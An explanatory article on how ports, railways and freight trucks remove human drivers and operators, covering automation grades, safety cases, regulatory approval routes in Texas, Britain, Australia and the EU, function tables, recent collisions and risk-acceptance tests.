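# Removing human operators from automated ports, railways and freight vehicles under safety regulation

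## What it means to remove the operator, and who gives permission

Some freight trains, port vehicles and trucks now run with nobody aboard. For most of their history, these machines carried drivers, who also watched the track or road, noticed smoke, climbed down to inspect faults and dealt with the police after a crash. Safety rules for railways, roads and workplaces developed around the driver. A company that removes the driver has to find another way to do this safety work, and it may have to persuade a regulator that its method is good enough. The amount of persuasion needed varies a lot between railways, ports and highways.

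At 1:16 a.m. on 29 April 2026, a tractor-trailer left a truck park in northeast Houston with a paying load and nobody in the cab. It drove 231 miles north on Interstate 45 to Hutchins, just south of Dallas, arriving at 4:57 a.m. According to FreightWaves' *Houston, We Have Liftoff* (2026), the truck's owner, Bot Auto, which has 12 tractors and 80 employees, used no safety driver, remote operator or observer (someone who rides along but isn't there to drive).

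Ryan Transportation, a freight broker, booked the load, and Texas did not have to approve the trip. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) before they run automated vehicles commercially. But according to TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), the department was taking applications by 21 April, with enforcement to begin on 28 May. The truck left Houston a month before enforcement began, so Bot Auto did not have to wait for an answer, whether or not it had applied. As far as that law was concerned, Bot Auto itself judged whether the trip was safe enough, on grounds it had supplied.

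### Four meanings of "no operator"

"Driverless" and "unmanned" can each mean four different things: nobody is driving, nobody is aboard, nobody is on site, or nobody is watching. Any one of these can be true without the others, so they don't work well as successive levels of automation.

A remotely driven crane has nobody aboard, but it still has an operator, who works the controls from a desk and whose attention matters as much as it did in the cab. Hutchison Ports, which runs Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, has built a private 5G network partly to support remote-controlled cranes, according to Computer Weekly's *Hutchison Ports completes private 5G network at UK hub*.

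The opposite case is a metro train with an attendant aboard but nobody driving. London's Docklands Light Railway has worked this way since 1987. The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, notes in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) that the line is technically capable of running with no staff on its trains. So an attendant's presence does not prove that the technology needs one.

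An observer may have even less to do, though the truck looks similar from outside. Aurora, a developer of automated trucks, put observers in the driver's seat after its 2025 launch because the truck manufacturer Paccar asked for them. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that the company maintained they could sit in any seat, since they do not operate the truck while it drives itself. They monitor the trip and help with breakdowns. Bot Auto's claim to have run the first "fully humanless" truckload in the United States depends heavily on whether such an observer counts.

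Sites without people are rarer than vehicles without drivers. Felixstowe has now ordered enough automated terminal trucks to bring its fleet to 100, according to Fleetpoint's *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100*. The trucks carry containers between the quay and the stacks with no driver aboard, among vehicles that people drive. Senk's *Safety Aspects in Unattended Train Operation (UTO)* (2024) describes how Wiener Linien, which runs Vienna's metro, is preparing for trains without staff but still plans to have a staffed control centre and operators who constantly patrol the line.

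"Nobody watching" is the hardest of the four to define. The Felixstowe trucks need a fast, steady radio link so that operators can watch live video and intervene remotely. In an interview in Fox News' *Humanless big rig completes first US freight run*, Bot Auto's chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, acknowledged that his company may have "operational visibility" of a truck, much as an airport tower can monitor a plane without flying it. His condition is that the design never needs a human to notice, decide or react within one minute to keep the truck safe. The distinction is useful because someone watching a machine is doing part of the driver's work only if the machine's safety depends on being watched, though Hou is describing his own company's product.

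| Case | Who drives | Staff aboard | Staff on site | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely driven crane | A person at a distance | None | Usually, elsewhere in the terminal | The person driving |
| Metro train with attendant | The system | An attendant | Yes | A control centre |
| Truck with observer | The system | An observer | Only the observer | The observer, without supervising the driving |
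| Felixstowe terminal truck | The system | None | Yes, including drivers of other vehicles | Operators who can intervene remotely |
| Bot Auto truck | The system | None | None along the road | Possibly someone, with no duty to react within a minute |

An unattended machine works with no staff aboard or beside it, though people may still watch from a distance. A driverless machine has nobody driving it, but staff may be aboard or nearby to handle doors, faults or emergencies. Official vocabularies do not fully agree on whether "driverless" implies that someone is aboard. *Railway applications* (2009), the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for automated metros, uses "driverless" for a train with staff on board and "unattended" for one without. For road vehicles, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses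 "driverless operation" both for an empty vehicle and for one whose occupants have no part in the driving.

### Railway grades and road levels

Railways classify trains by grade of automation (GoA), which the IEC defines by how staff and technical systems share the basic functions of running a train.

- At GoA0 the driver drives on sight, with full responsibility.
- At GoA1 the driver still accelerates and brakes, and the signalling system supervises.
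- At GoA2 the system accelerates and brakes while a driver in the front cab watches the track and stops the train if something is wrong.
- At GoA3 nobody has to watch the track, but staff remain on board.
- At GoA4 the train runs with no staff on board.

A grade describes who does what but does not establish that the arrangement is safe enough. IEC leaves that decision to the railway authority, in agreement with its regulator, after a risk analysis of the particular line. IEC wrote the standard for urban trains on exclusive track and left out intercity and mainline services. People use the grades for heavy freight railways anyway because the vocabulary is convenient, but an ore train crossing open country has hazards that the standard was not meant to cover.

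The road equivalent is a set of levels from 0 to 5, published by SAE International, an engineering association. The important boundary for freight lies between Levels 3 and 4. At both levels the automated system does all of the moment-to-moment driving, including steering, braking, and watching for and responding to hazards. When something fails, a Level 3 system may call on a person, who has to be ready to take over, while a Level 4 system must reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle with a fault turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. A truck driving on a highway with nobody inside therefore has to be at least Level 4.

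Level 4 applies only within an operational design domain, the stated conditions of place, speed, weather and traffic in which the system is designed to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of one feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Both could be Level 4, so the level alone doesn't indicate whether a truck can handle rain, roadworks or roads outside its usual route between two depots.

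SAE International intended the levels to be descriptive and attached no requirements to them. The Texas Legislature has since written them into law by defining an "automated motor vehicle" as one that can operate at Level 4 or 5. SAE International wrote the levels for roads that the public can use, including those on private campuses open to the public, so a terminal truck that never leaves a closed port is at best a borderline case. Neither scale was designed for container yards or mining railways.

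### The safety case

Neither a grade nor a level amounts to a finding of safety, so a company needs another way to show that its system is safe. It often uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An invented case for the Houston trip (not Bot Auto's own) shows how the four parts of a safety case fit together.

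The claim is what the company wants others to accept, for example that this truck can haul freight on this stretch of Interstate 45 at night, with no one aboard, at acceptable risk. The argument is the set of reasons the claim should hold: the truck detects what it must detect, stays within its operational design domain, and stops safely without help when a part fails. The evidence for each step might include test-track results, simulations, brake failure rates and a log of earlier trips with a safety driver. The assumptions are what the argument relies on without evidence, perhaps that the shoulder is wide enough to stop on, or that other drivers will see a dark truck standing there in time.

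A company that removes a driver should check its assumptions most carefully, because many of them cover things the driver used to handle. For instance, US federal rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway shoulder to set out warning triangles, which is possible only if someone is in the truck. Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* reports that in October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration granted an exemption that lets operators of Level 4 trucks use cab-mounted beacons instead until October 2031. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association called the exemption a "troubling precedent".

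A safety case can be excellent or self-serving, and the company that writes it wants to conclude that its system is safe enough to launch. Aurora, for example, declares its own safety case "closed" before a launch. The law determines whether anyone outside the company must read the safety case first.

### Four routes to permission

Railways are mostly regulated through **accreditation before operation**. In Australia, an operator must show the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) that it has the competence and capacity to manage its safety risks before it can be accredited and begin railway operations. ONRSR is judging the organisation more than the machine, and it can attach conditions to the accreditation. According to ONRSR's *Major Projects*, all major projects need a new or varied accreditation, and new signalling or new trains will usually count as major projects. AutoHaul,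 the mining company Rio Tinto's ore railway in Western Australia, went through this process.

Some American states, including Texas since 28 May 2026, issue **permits for automated vehicles or fleets** on public roads. The authority licenses a named company to run listed vehicles, and it can restrict or withdraw the permit. How much a permit proves depends entirely on what the authority asks for before granting it.

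Under **the developer's own declaration**, the company decides that its vehicle is ready, says so, and takes responsibility for the consequences. Driverless trucking in the United States developed largely this way, and the Houston trip is an example.

Ports and private yards mostly rely on the **general workplace-safety duty**. The employer must assess and control the risks to workers and others, as it would for a forklift, but no authority has to approve the automation itself before it starts. In Britain, the duty to assess comes from the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999. It also covers railways, where railway-specific rules add to it.

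Real systems mix these approaches. The Texas authorization described in TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* is close to a signed declaration, though its name suggests a permit. The applicant acknowledges a statement that the vehicle can obey traffic law, carries a recording device, complies with federal law, can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails, and is registered and insured. The applicant also certifies that the state police have its plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle. The department does not list a safety case or test results among the required documents. It charges no fee, and the authorization does not expire.

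TxDMV's stronger powers apply after authorization. It can suspend, restrict or revoke an authorization if a vehicle is in unsafe condition and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, but the company first gets time to fix the problem. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced that the public can also file complaints now that enforcement has begun. The argument for this design is that roadside police and the threat of losing authorization discipline companies without making officials judge software they may not understand. The objection is that Texas mostly waits for evidence of danger on the road, whereas a railway regulator can refuse permission before the first train moves.

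Relying on the workplace duty has a different weakness. It allows automation, and Felixstowe's trucks have worked among human drivers since June 2023, but it can leave a port unsure whether it has done enough. *UK ports must move beyond automation trials to seize a global opportunity* (Cracknell, 2026) describes a patchwork of rules for land, water and road that leaves ports unsure about safety assurance and liability. Cracknell directs a government-backed programme that promotes this technology, so he has reason to dwell on obstacles. Still, the complaint makes sense, because where no one has to approve a system, the port gets no official confirmation that its precautions are sufficient. He expects the next practical step to be short automated runs from ports to nearby depots and rail terminals. The workplace duty would no longer be enough once a truck left the port, even if the truck and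 its software stayed the same.

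## The safety functions an operator performs

Whichever route to permission a company takes, it must know what the driver did before it can show that it has replaced them. Companies usually list every safety function the driver performed, then assign each one to the automated system, to remaining staff (in a control room, for example) or to nobody. A function can reasonably be left unassigned if the hazard has disappeared too, as when a train carries no passengers and so needs no one to watch the doors. If the hazard remains, the unassigned function is a safety gap.

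The Office of Rail and Road tells any British railway planning GoA2 or above, including metros, to carry out a risk assessment before it automates. The assessment must consider how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone performs each basic function of running a train.

### The IEC table, row by row

The list of basic functions comes from IEC 62267, the standard for automated metros. The Office reproduces it in its July 2024 principles for unattended passenger trains. In the table below, "Staff" means operations staff are responsible for the function, though they may use equipment to perform it. "System" means equipment performs it.

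| Function | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure a safe route | Staff (system controls the points) | System | System | System | System |
| Keep trains safely apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Ensure a safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Control acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | Staff (see below) | System | System |
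| Prevent collisions with obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Prevent collisions with people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Control passenger doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Prevent injuries between cars, or between platform and train | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Ensure safe starting conditions | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
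| Put the train into service or take it out | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Supervise the train's condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detect and manage emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

The first three rows cover safe movement. A route is safe when the points, the movable rails at a junction, lie the right way for the train. At GoA0 the system already controls the points, but staff are responsible for ensuring the route is safe. From GoA1 the signalling takes over the route and the distance between trains, and from GoA2 the system also controls speed. Automation therefore takes over much of the work of keeping trains apart while drivers are still in the cab.

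In the row for acceleration and braking, the Office of Rail and Road's copy gives the job to staff at GoA2, although IEC describes GoA2 as the grade at which the system accelerates and brakes. The Office's entry, which also appears in its consultation draft of January 2022, is probably a copying error, and IEC's description is the better guide.

The next two rows, preventing collisions with obstacles and with people, both pass to the system at GoA3.

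The next rows of the table cover doors, gaps and starting conditions, all of which a GoA3 railway can automate or leave to an attendant. The attendant also keeps the functions in the two rows after that, putting the train in or out of service and supervising its condition. An attendant who seems to be doing little may therefore be responsible for half the functions in the table, and a railway moving from GoA3 to GoA4 has to reassign everything the attendant does.

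The last row covers diagnosing faults, detecting fire or smoke, detecting a derailment, answering emergency calls and evacuating the train. It is the only row in which the IEC lets people do some of the work at GoA4, as long as they are in the control centre.

Neither the grades nor a cell marked "system" shows that the job gets done safely. In September 2026 Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) began a preliminary examination of a wrong-side failure near Welshpool, in Wales, involving the European Train Control System, which performs functions from the top of the table. A wrong-side failure leaves equipment in a less safe state, whereas well-designed equipment would stop the trains when it failed.

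### Conditions for running with no driver

The Office calls its 2024 principles for passenger trains "factors to be considered", but it words many of them as requirements. Each one moves a task from the driver, who did it by looking or deciding, to a device, a procedure or a person in a control room.

Before a crewed train starts, the signal gives permission to go and the driver judges whether the train is fit to move. The Office of Rail and Road separates these two decisions. Even with permission from the signalling, an unattended train entering service must be unable to move until its onboard control system positively confirms that moving is safe. There must also be no outstanding emergency alarm or maintenance restriction, and the external doors must be closed and locked. Because the confirmation must be positive, a failed sensor or lost message should keep the train stationary. A train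 that has stopped between stations needs a new confirmation before it moves. If none arrives within a set time, the operator treats the train as failed and starts to recover it.

The train must also detect its own derailment anywhere on the system, including in a depot, and apply the brakes. It must then alert the controllers so that they or the system can stop other trains approaching the site. On a crewed train, the driver would alert the controllers.

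The Office asks for obstacle detection "where necessary for safety" and so far as is reasonably practicable, which leaves a railway some room to argue that fences or platform doors make it unnecessary. Where a railway does fit detectors, their range should increase with the train's speed. A train braking at a steady rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Doubling the speed from 30 to 60 mph therefore quadruples the stopping distance, which may then exceed the range of a detector that was adequate at 30 mph.

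Drivers also check the line as they drive along it. If unattended service has stopped for more than 24 hours, the operator must send a proving train along the whole line before unattended trains carry passengers again. The proving train can be unattended if it is empty and slow enough for its detectors to stop it short of an obstacle. After repairs, an empty train must run through the affected section, however short the closure was. The Office of Rail and Road's 2022 draft was stricter and required a sweep before each day's service unless trains ran round the clock. A metro that closes for five hours a night would have needed a daily sweep, which the final version doesn't require.

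After a detector stops a train for an obstacle, an authorised and competent person must decide that it can continue. Before the train moves, that person must record the suspected cause, how they resolved it, and that it is safe to continue. The 2022 draft required the cause to be "known". "Suspected" is more realistic, since a fox or a plastic bag will often have gone by the time anyone looks, but it also lets a controller restart a train on a guess. Requiring a written record at least makes it harder to keep pressing reset, and the railway can examine the records if trains keep stopping at the same place.

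### Work that no job description lists

Most of these conditions cover functions that somebody could have written down in advance. Drivers also perform implicit functions, which are safety tasks that a person does even though no job description or function table lists them. Drivers do these tasks because they are there and paying attention. They feel a rough patch of track and report it, smell smoke, see a person behaving oddly near the platform edge, or ask the controller to repeat an instruction that makes no sense.

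The Office of Rail and Road asks railways to consider matters "indirectly addressed by the presence of a driver", such as track defects, infrastructure failures, severe weather and the behaviour of people when no staff are on the train. The same passage in the 2022 draft does not include the last example. The Office suggests sensors on the train and cameras at critical places as possible substitutes, and it wants the result to be at least as good as with a driver.

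A driver may feel the wheels slide on slippery rails and warn the control room, but the IEC table does not include this function. In its annual report, RAIB (2026) describes a collision near Talerddig, in Wales, in which a westbound train failed to stop in a passing loop and ran onto a single line towards an eastbound train. The rails had little grip that autumn evening, the equipment that drops sand to restore grip was not operating, and the train's approach speed also contributed. The Office separately requires an unattended system to detect low grip and alert its controllers.

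Some of the Office's other rules rely on work that operators do implicitly, but don't provide a replacement for it. An unattended train may not enter a station or tunnel with a *known* fire unless an authorised person allows it, and it may not continue unattended where a person is *known* to be on the track, or where there is good reason to suspect it. Both rules depend on somebody first finding out about the fire or the person, and on a crewed railway that could be the driver of the previous train.

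A driver aboard won't necessarily notice a derailment. On 23 October 2026, a container train from the London Gateway port derailed near Barking station in east London when the 20th of its 39 container wagons, counting from the front, came off the track. According to UKNIP's *Barking Freight Train Derailment* (2026), the train had stopped when its brakes came on, then started again about two minutes later, and the wagon derailed during these movements. The train carried on for about 0.7 miles, passing a platform, with the wagon's wheels running over sleepers and ballast.

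A signaller eventually saw that the system had lost detection of several sets of points, so it could no longer confirm their position, and contacted the driver. RAIB is investigating and has not established why the wagon derailed. The case shows that the person who notices a problem may be in the control room, which matters because a GoA4 railway automates some of the signaller's work as well as the driver's. Software that only logged the points as faulty might not have connected the faults with a train passing over them.

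A company can find some implicit functions by reviewing the calls its drivers make to the control room. It can also run the automated system with drivers aboard and log everything they do that the system didn't prompt. Both methods will mostly find common functions and may miss rare ones, such as refusing a dangerous order, which a driver might never have to do in a whole career.

### Elstow: a failure of an explicit duty

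On 19 June 2026 two passenger trains heading for London collided near Elstow, just south of Bedford. The crash killed the driver of the second train and injured more than 160 of the roughly 257 people on board. RAIB published an interim report on 1 October, which updates its first findings from June.

The first train had stopped unexpectedly after its emergency brake applied automatically. In June investigators attributed this to a fault in the train's automatic warning system, according to CNA's *Driver killed in UK train collision passed red signal*. The track circuit, which uses the rails to detect trains, showed that the line was occupied, and the signalling would have turned the signal behind the train red (Railnews, 2026). According to later findings reported in Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* (2026), video from the second train shows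 that the signal was correctly red and that the train passed it at about 58 mph while accelerating.

In the terms of the IEC table, which the IEC did not write for mainline railways, the system had done its part in keeping the trains apart once it showed a red light. The driver still had to see the light, understand it and brake. A single row of the table can contain several steps like this, and a company that assigns the whole row to "system" may overlook a step that a person performs.

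The warning system in the cab has a similar weakness. According to CNA, it sounds a horn as the train approaches any signal that isn't green, and the emergency brake comes on unless the driver presses a button. Pressing the button shows that the driver reacted to the horn, but the driver still has to slow the train. In June investigators could not yet comment on how the system had worked on the second train, because the crash had damaged the recorder at its front. Hutchinson (2026), in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*, summarises the interim findings as "a sequence of missed warnings, unrecognised alarms". RAIB is still investigating why the train passed the signal, so it is too early to blame the driver's inattention.

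The published speeds also give a rough estimate of how far ahead an obstacle detector would have had to see. The driver braked about 10 seconds before the impact, at about 76 mph, and the train was travelling at about 50 mph when it hit. (RAIB's June figures were nine seconds and 49 mph.) If the braking was steady, the train decelerated at about 1.2 m/s² and covered about 280 metres, but it would have needed about 500 metres to stop. To prevent the collision, a detector looking along the track would have had to see the stationary train much earlier than the driver braked for it, and the approach was on a right-hand curve. That is a strong reason to rely on signalling to keep trains apart and to treat forward detection as a backup.

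As far as RAIB has established, no implicit function failed at Elstow. Stopping at a red signal is one of a driver's most explicit duties, and a system that enforced the stop without waiting for the driver would have prevented this failure. Elstow therefore supports automating that step. A fault in automatic protection complicates this a little, because it left the first train standing on the main line.

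### Urda: a failure after the system dropped out

The collision near Urda, in Spain, counts more heavily against removing the driver. On 28 October 2026, an AVE high-speed train run by Renfe, the state operator, hit the back of a stationary train run by its competitor Iryo on the Madrid-Seville line. Aitat, Spain's transport accident investigation authority, put the toll at 69 dead and 200 injured in the first official report.

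Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) describes the sequence of events. At 8:31 a.m. a fault occurred in LZB, the system that continuously monitors speed and can brake a train automatically. Trains kept running under a different signalling system, and controllers and drivers exchanged instructions by telephone. At 8:36 the control centre at Atocha station in Madrid told the AVE driver to switch LZB off and on again and resume normal speed. At 8:48 the driver of the Iryo train reported again that she could not start it. The AVE hit the Iryo train at 8:53, at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h.

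Another driver reportedly did question such an order. Sur in English's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026) describes a different Iryo train, about 50 km away and bound for Madrid, whose driver received an incorrect instruction to resume normal service, spotted the mistake and insisted on going more slowly. The article first presents this as confirmed by investigators, but later only as "reported".

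Doubting an instruction is an implicit function, and it mattered here because LZB had failed. The IEC table assigns keeping trains apart to the system from GoA1 upwards. Without LZB, that job depended much more on a controller and drivers communicating by telephone. A company that plans to remove its drivers therefore needs a second function table for degraded mode, when the railway runs under special rules because part of its normal protection has failed. The people named in that table have to be available at once and know that the job is now theirs.

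The Office's British conditions would not obviously have prevented a crash like this on an unattended train. The onboard system has to confirm that the train is safe to move, and it could do so for a working train with its doors shut even if another train stood on the line ahead. An obstacle detector would also struggle, because a train travelling at 200 km/h needs about 1.3 km to stop at the braking rate from Elstow. The missing check is whether the instruction makes sense, given that the protection has failed and nobody has confirmed that the line is clear. A designer could build that check into the train or the control centre, for example by making normal speed unavailable until the protection is working and the line is confirmed clear. This would probably work more consistently than relying on a driver to question the instruction, since the AVE's driver apparently went ahead.

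This account could change, because when Aitat published its first report it had not interviewed the drivers or controllers, and the police had not downloaded the data recorders. Sur in English reports that Aitat rejected the transport minister's claim that a single human error was to blame and pointed to a "chain of faults, instructions and actions". Aitat had not ruled out any possible cause and has, in principle, a year to publish its final report. The two drivers may also have received different information along with their orders, so it is too early to say that one showed better judgement than the other.

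### Redoing the table for a container carrier

Freight needs a different list of safety functions. The table below gives one for an invented battery-powered carrier that moves containers, some holding dangerous goods, between a quay and a rail terminal on one site. The carrier has nobody aboard and sometimes tows a trailer. The table keeps the IEC rows that still apply and adds the ones needed for cargo. The assignments are illustrative, and a real site would have to justify each of them.

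| Function | What the driver did | Who might do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route and separation | Followed lanes and gave way | System, with site traffic control |
| Safe speed, acceleration and braking | Adjusted for load, corners and wet ground | System, using the weight of the load |
| Obstacles and people | Watched the road | System, helped by fences and access rules |
| Passenger doors and platform gaps | Not applicable | Nobody, because the hazard is absent |
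| Safe starting conditions | Checked that the crane had let go and nobody was close | System, with confirmation from the crane |
| Entry into service and vehicle condition | Walked round it and listened for faults | Maintenance staff, then system |
| Load security | Checked the locks and noticed a leaning container | Sensors on the locks, with a camera check at the crane |
| Coupling the trailer | Connected it and tested the connection | Ground staff or an automatic coupler |
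| Dangerous goods | Knew what was aboard and told firefighters | Control room, from the cargo records |
| Battery fire | Saw or smelled smoke, stopped and called for help | Sensors, then control room and site fire crew |
| Doubting an instruction | Stopped and called the dispatcher | Unassigned |

Without the passenger rows, the carrier looks simpler than a metro train, but it also loses some safety work that passengers do. The Office of Rail and Road requires that passengers on an unattended train can speak to a controller in an emergency, so a person who smells burning can report it. The carrier has no one aboard to do that, so its fire sensors have to be good enough to work without human backup.

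The carrier must still meet certain conditions before it starts, though not the same ones. Nobody can get caught in a door, but the carrier could drive off while a crane is still attached to its container. The Office's idea of positive confirmation fits well here. The carrier would stay still until signals confirm that the crane has released the container and the locks are holding it.

Coupling may put a worker next to a machine that can move by itself. The danger also exists with drivers aboard. RAIB has reported on an unsafe movement of locomotives during coupling on the Bluebell Railway, in East Sussex, in August 2025. If the site keeps ground staff for this job, it needs a way to immobilise the carrier and show them that it can't move. An automatic coupler would take the worker out of danger, but a device must then test the connection, as the driver used to. Barking suggests that a vehicle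 towing others also needs sensors well behind its front end.

Dangerous goods and battery fire belong in separate rows because different people need to act, but the site has to plan for both happening together. When a fire alarm goes off on an unattended train, the Office requires the control room to receive an alarm and the controller's screen to show pictures from the train immediately. A controller at the port would also need to know what is in the container above the battery and in the stacks nearby, and would have to pass this on before a fire crew approached. If the same carrier went onto a public road, the operator would have to add more rows, including one for warning triangles.

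To illustrate the last row, suppose the dispatch software sends the carrier down a lane where a repair crew is working, because someone forgot to enter the closure. A driver would see the crew and query the order. The carrier might detect the workers and stop. It could also refuse orders that conflict with recorded closures, but that wouldn't help here because nobody recorded this one. The site could require the crew to block the lane physically before starting work, which would make this job an explicit duty of the remaining staff.

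## How safe an unattended operation has to be

After assigning every function to a machine or a person, a company still has to determine how well each function must be performed. Neither machines nor the drivers they replace are perfectly safe, so the company needs an acceptance test, which is a rule for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough. Regulators use several such tests, and an operation can pass one and fail another.

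### At least as good as the human operator

The most intuitive test compares the new operation with the one it replaces. The Office of Rail and Road expects an unattended railway as a whole to be at least as safe as one with human drivers and signallers. It also applies a stricter test, expecting the same of each function that equipment takes over from a person. An unattended train that was better than a driver at stopping for red signals but worse at noticing smoke could be safer overall and still fail this stricter test.

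*Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021), a report written for a port automation project, describes the whole-system version under its French name, *globalement au moins équivalent* ("at least equivalent overall"). Its weakness is that if a terminal has a terrible safety record, an automated replacement can meet the standard without being very safe.

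They also describe minimum endogenous mortality, a test that avoids this problem by setting an absolute limit. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group in industrial countries, about 2 in 10,000 a year for children aged 5 to 15. Any one technical system may add at most 5% of that, because a person may be exposed to as many as 20 systems at once. The limit is therefore 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

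### So far as is reasonably practicable

British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Tiusanen and colleagues explain that an employer has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Engineers sometimes express "grossly" as a disproportion factor. With a factor of 3, the employer may reject a measure only if it costs more than three times the value of its benefit. The factor should rise with the size of the risk. Following established good practice is often enough to meet the requirement.

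This test can give a different result from the previous one. Suppose a port replaces its drivers with automated trucks and expects deaths on the site to fall from one in 50 years to one in 100. The new operation is clearly safer than the old one. But suppose that gates that stop the trucks whenever someone opens them would cost £100,000 over 20 years and prevent four-fifths of the remaining deaths, or 0.16 deaths in that time. Tiusanen and colleagues cite a British official value of £1,336,800 for preventing a death, in 2003 prices, which makes the gates worth about £214,000, so the port has to install them. With a disproportion factor of 3, it would have to install them even if they cost £600,000.

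Conversely, a port might adopt every reasonably practicable measure and still have more deaths than it had with drivers, because nobody has invented an affordable replacement for something the drivers did. Cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, but below that limit the "reasonably practicable" test doesn't set any particular level of safety.

### The three European routes

The European Union's common safety method for railways, which the European Commission (2013) adopted and later amended, applies to significant changes. Whether a change is significant depends on how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether the company could monitor or reverse it. It would be hard to argue that removing the driver from a main line is insignificant. In the 2015 version, the company can show that a risk is acceptable in any of three ways:

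- It can follow a **code of practice**, a set of written rules that the railway industry widely recognises and that controls the hazard in question. The company then doesn't have to analyse that risk any further.
- It can compare its system with a **reference system** that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The two must have similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings, and the company must show that any differences leave its own system at least as safe.
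- It can make an **explicit risk estimation**, working out how often the hazard would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then comparing the result with criteria based on legal requirements.

The first two would be hard to apply to a driverless freight line. The IEC's standard for automated metros doesn't cover main lines, and a metro on its own fenced track is a poor reference for a freight train that runs over level crossings and may encounter cattle. Many of the new hazards would therefore need explicit estimation. In *Issues of safety of autonomous railway operation at the GoA3 and GoA4*, Leso and Kacar (2025) were still looking for minimum criteria for judging such trains safe enough.

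The company also chooses which route to take. An independent body assesses its work but may not impose a route, and the national safety authority can't demand extra analysis unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This spares companies repeated requests for paperwork, but also lets them pick the route that suits them best.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, notes that the Law Commissions had earlier considered two other standards: as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The department argues that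 a careful driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

The draft has ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adjusting to the weather. Parliament still has to approve the final version, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The trade body supports the use of behaviours rather than numerical targets. Similarly, a United Nations forum adopted regulations in June 2026 that require an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also show that the system poses "no unreasonable risk".

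Examiners can test behaviour before a vehicle goes into service, which is an advantage. But the department assumes that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, they will be as safe as careful drivers are as a group. That inference is reasonable for a person, because someone who handles an hour of difficult traffic well probably won't drive into a parked fire engine the next day. Software, though, can be excellent at nearly everything and still fail badly in one unusual situation that the examiner didn't test.

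### Hazard rates and integrity levels

A company that estimates risk explicitly usually needs a tolerable hazard rate for each function, which is the highest rate at which the function may fail dangerously. Engineers calculate it by working backwards from an accident rate they would accept.

Suppose a port decides that brake failure on one of its container carriers should kill someone no more than once in 100,000 years of operation. If one dangerous brake failure in 100 would be fatal, the brakes must fail dangerously no more than once in 1,000 years. At 6,000 operating hours a year, that is once in 6 million hours, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

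A safety integrity level (SIL) is a band of these failure rates, together with the design and checking work needed to justify claiming that level. There are four levels, and SIL 4 is the most demanding. The carrier's brakes would need SIL 2, which covers rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. The European method sets its own targets for railway equipment. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that affects a large group of people and causes multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it shows that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million operating hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

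These numbers work well for a brake circuit. Its job is easy to specify, since the brakes should come on when the controller commands it or the power fails. Engineers can measure how often each valve and relay breaks, then combine the rates. They can add a second circuit and calculate the improvement, provided the same fault won't disable both.

Software that has to decide whether a grey shape ahead is a person or a tarpaulin can get it wrong even when no part is broken. It may make the same mistake every time it sees that kind of shape in that kind of light, so the error rate depends on how often those conditions occur. A rate measured on sunny afternoons in one yard may be useless in another yard in November.

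Fowler and Graebner (2023) argue in *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems* that engineers should first show that a safety system would reduce risk enough if it never broke down, and only then consider breakdowns. An obstacle detector with flawless electronics is still inadequate if it can't detect obstacles far enough ahead for the train to stop. *Missing the Mark 2* (2024), a paper on railway signalling, examines whether hazard rates and integrity levels are still useful when the system contains artificial intelligence. They probably are for the computer that runs the software and the brakes it controls, but they are much less useful for judging whether the software's decisions are right.

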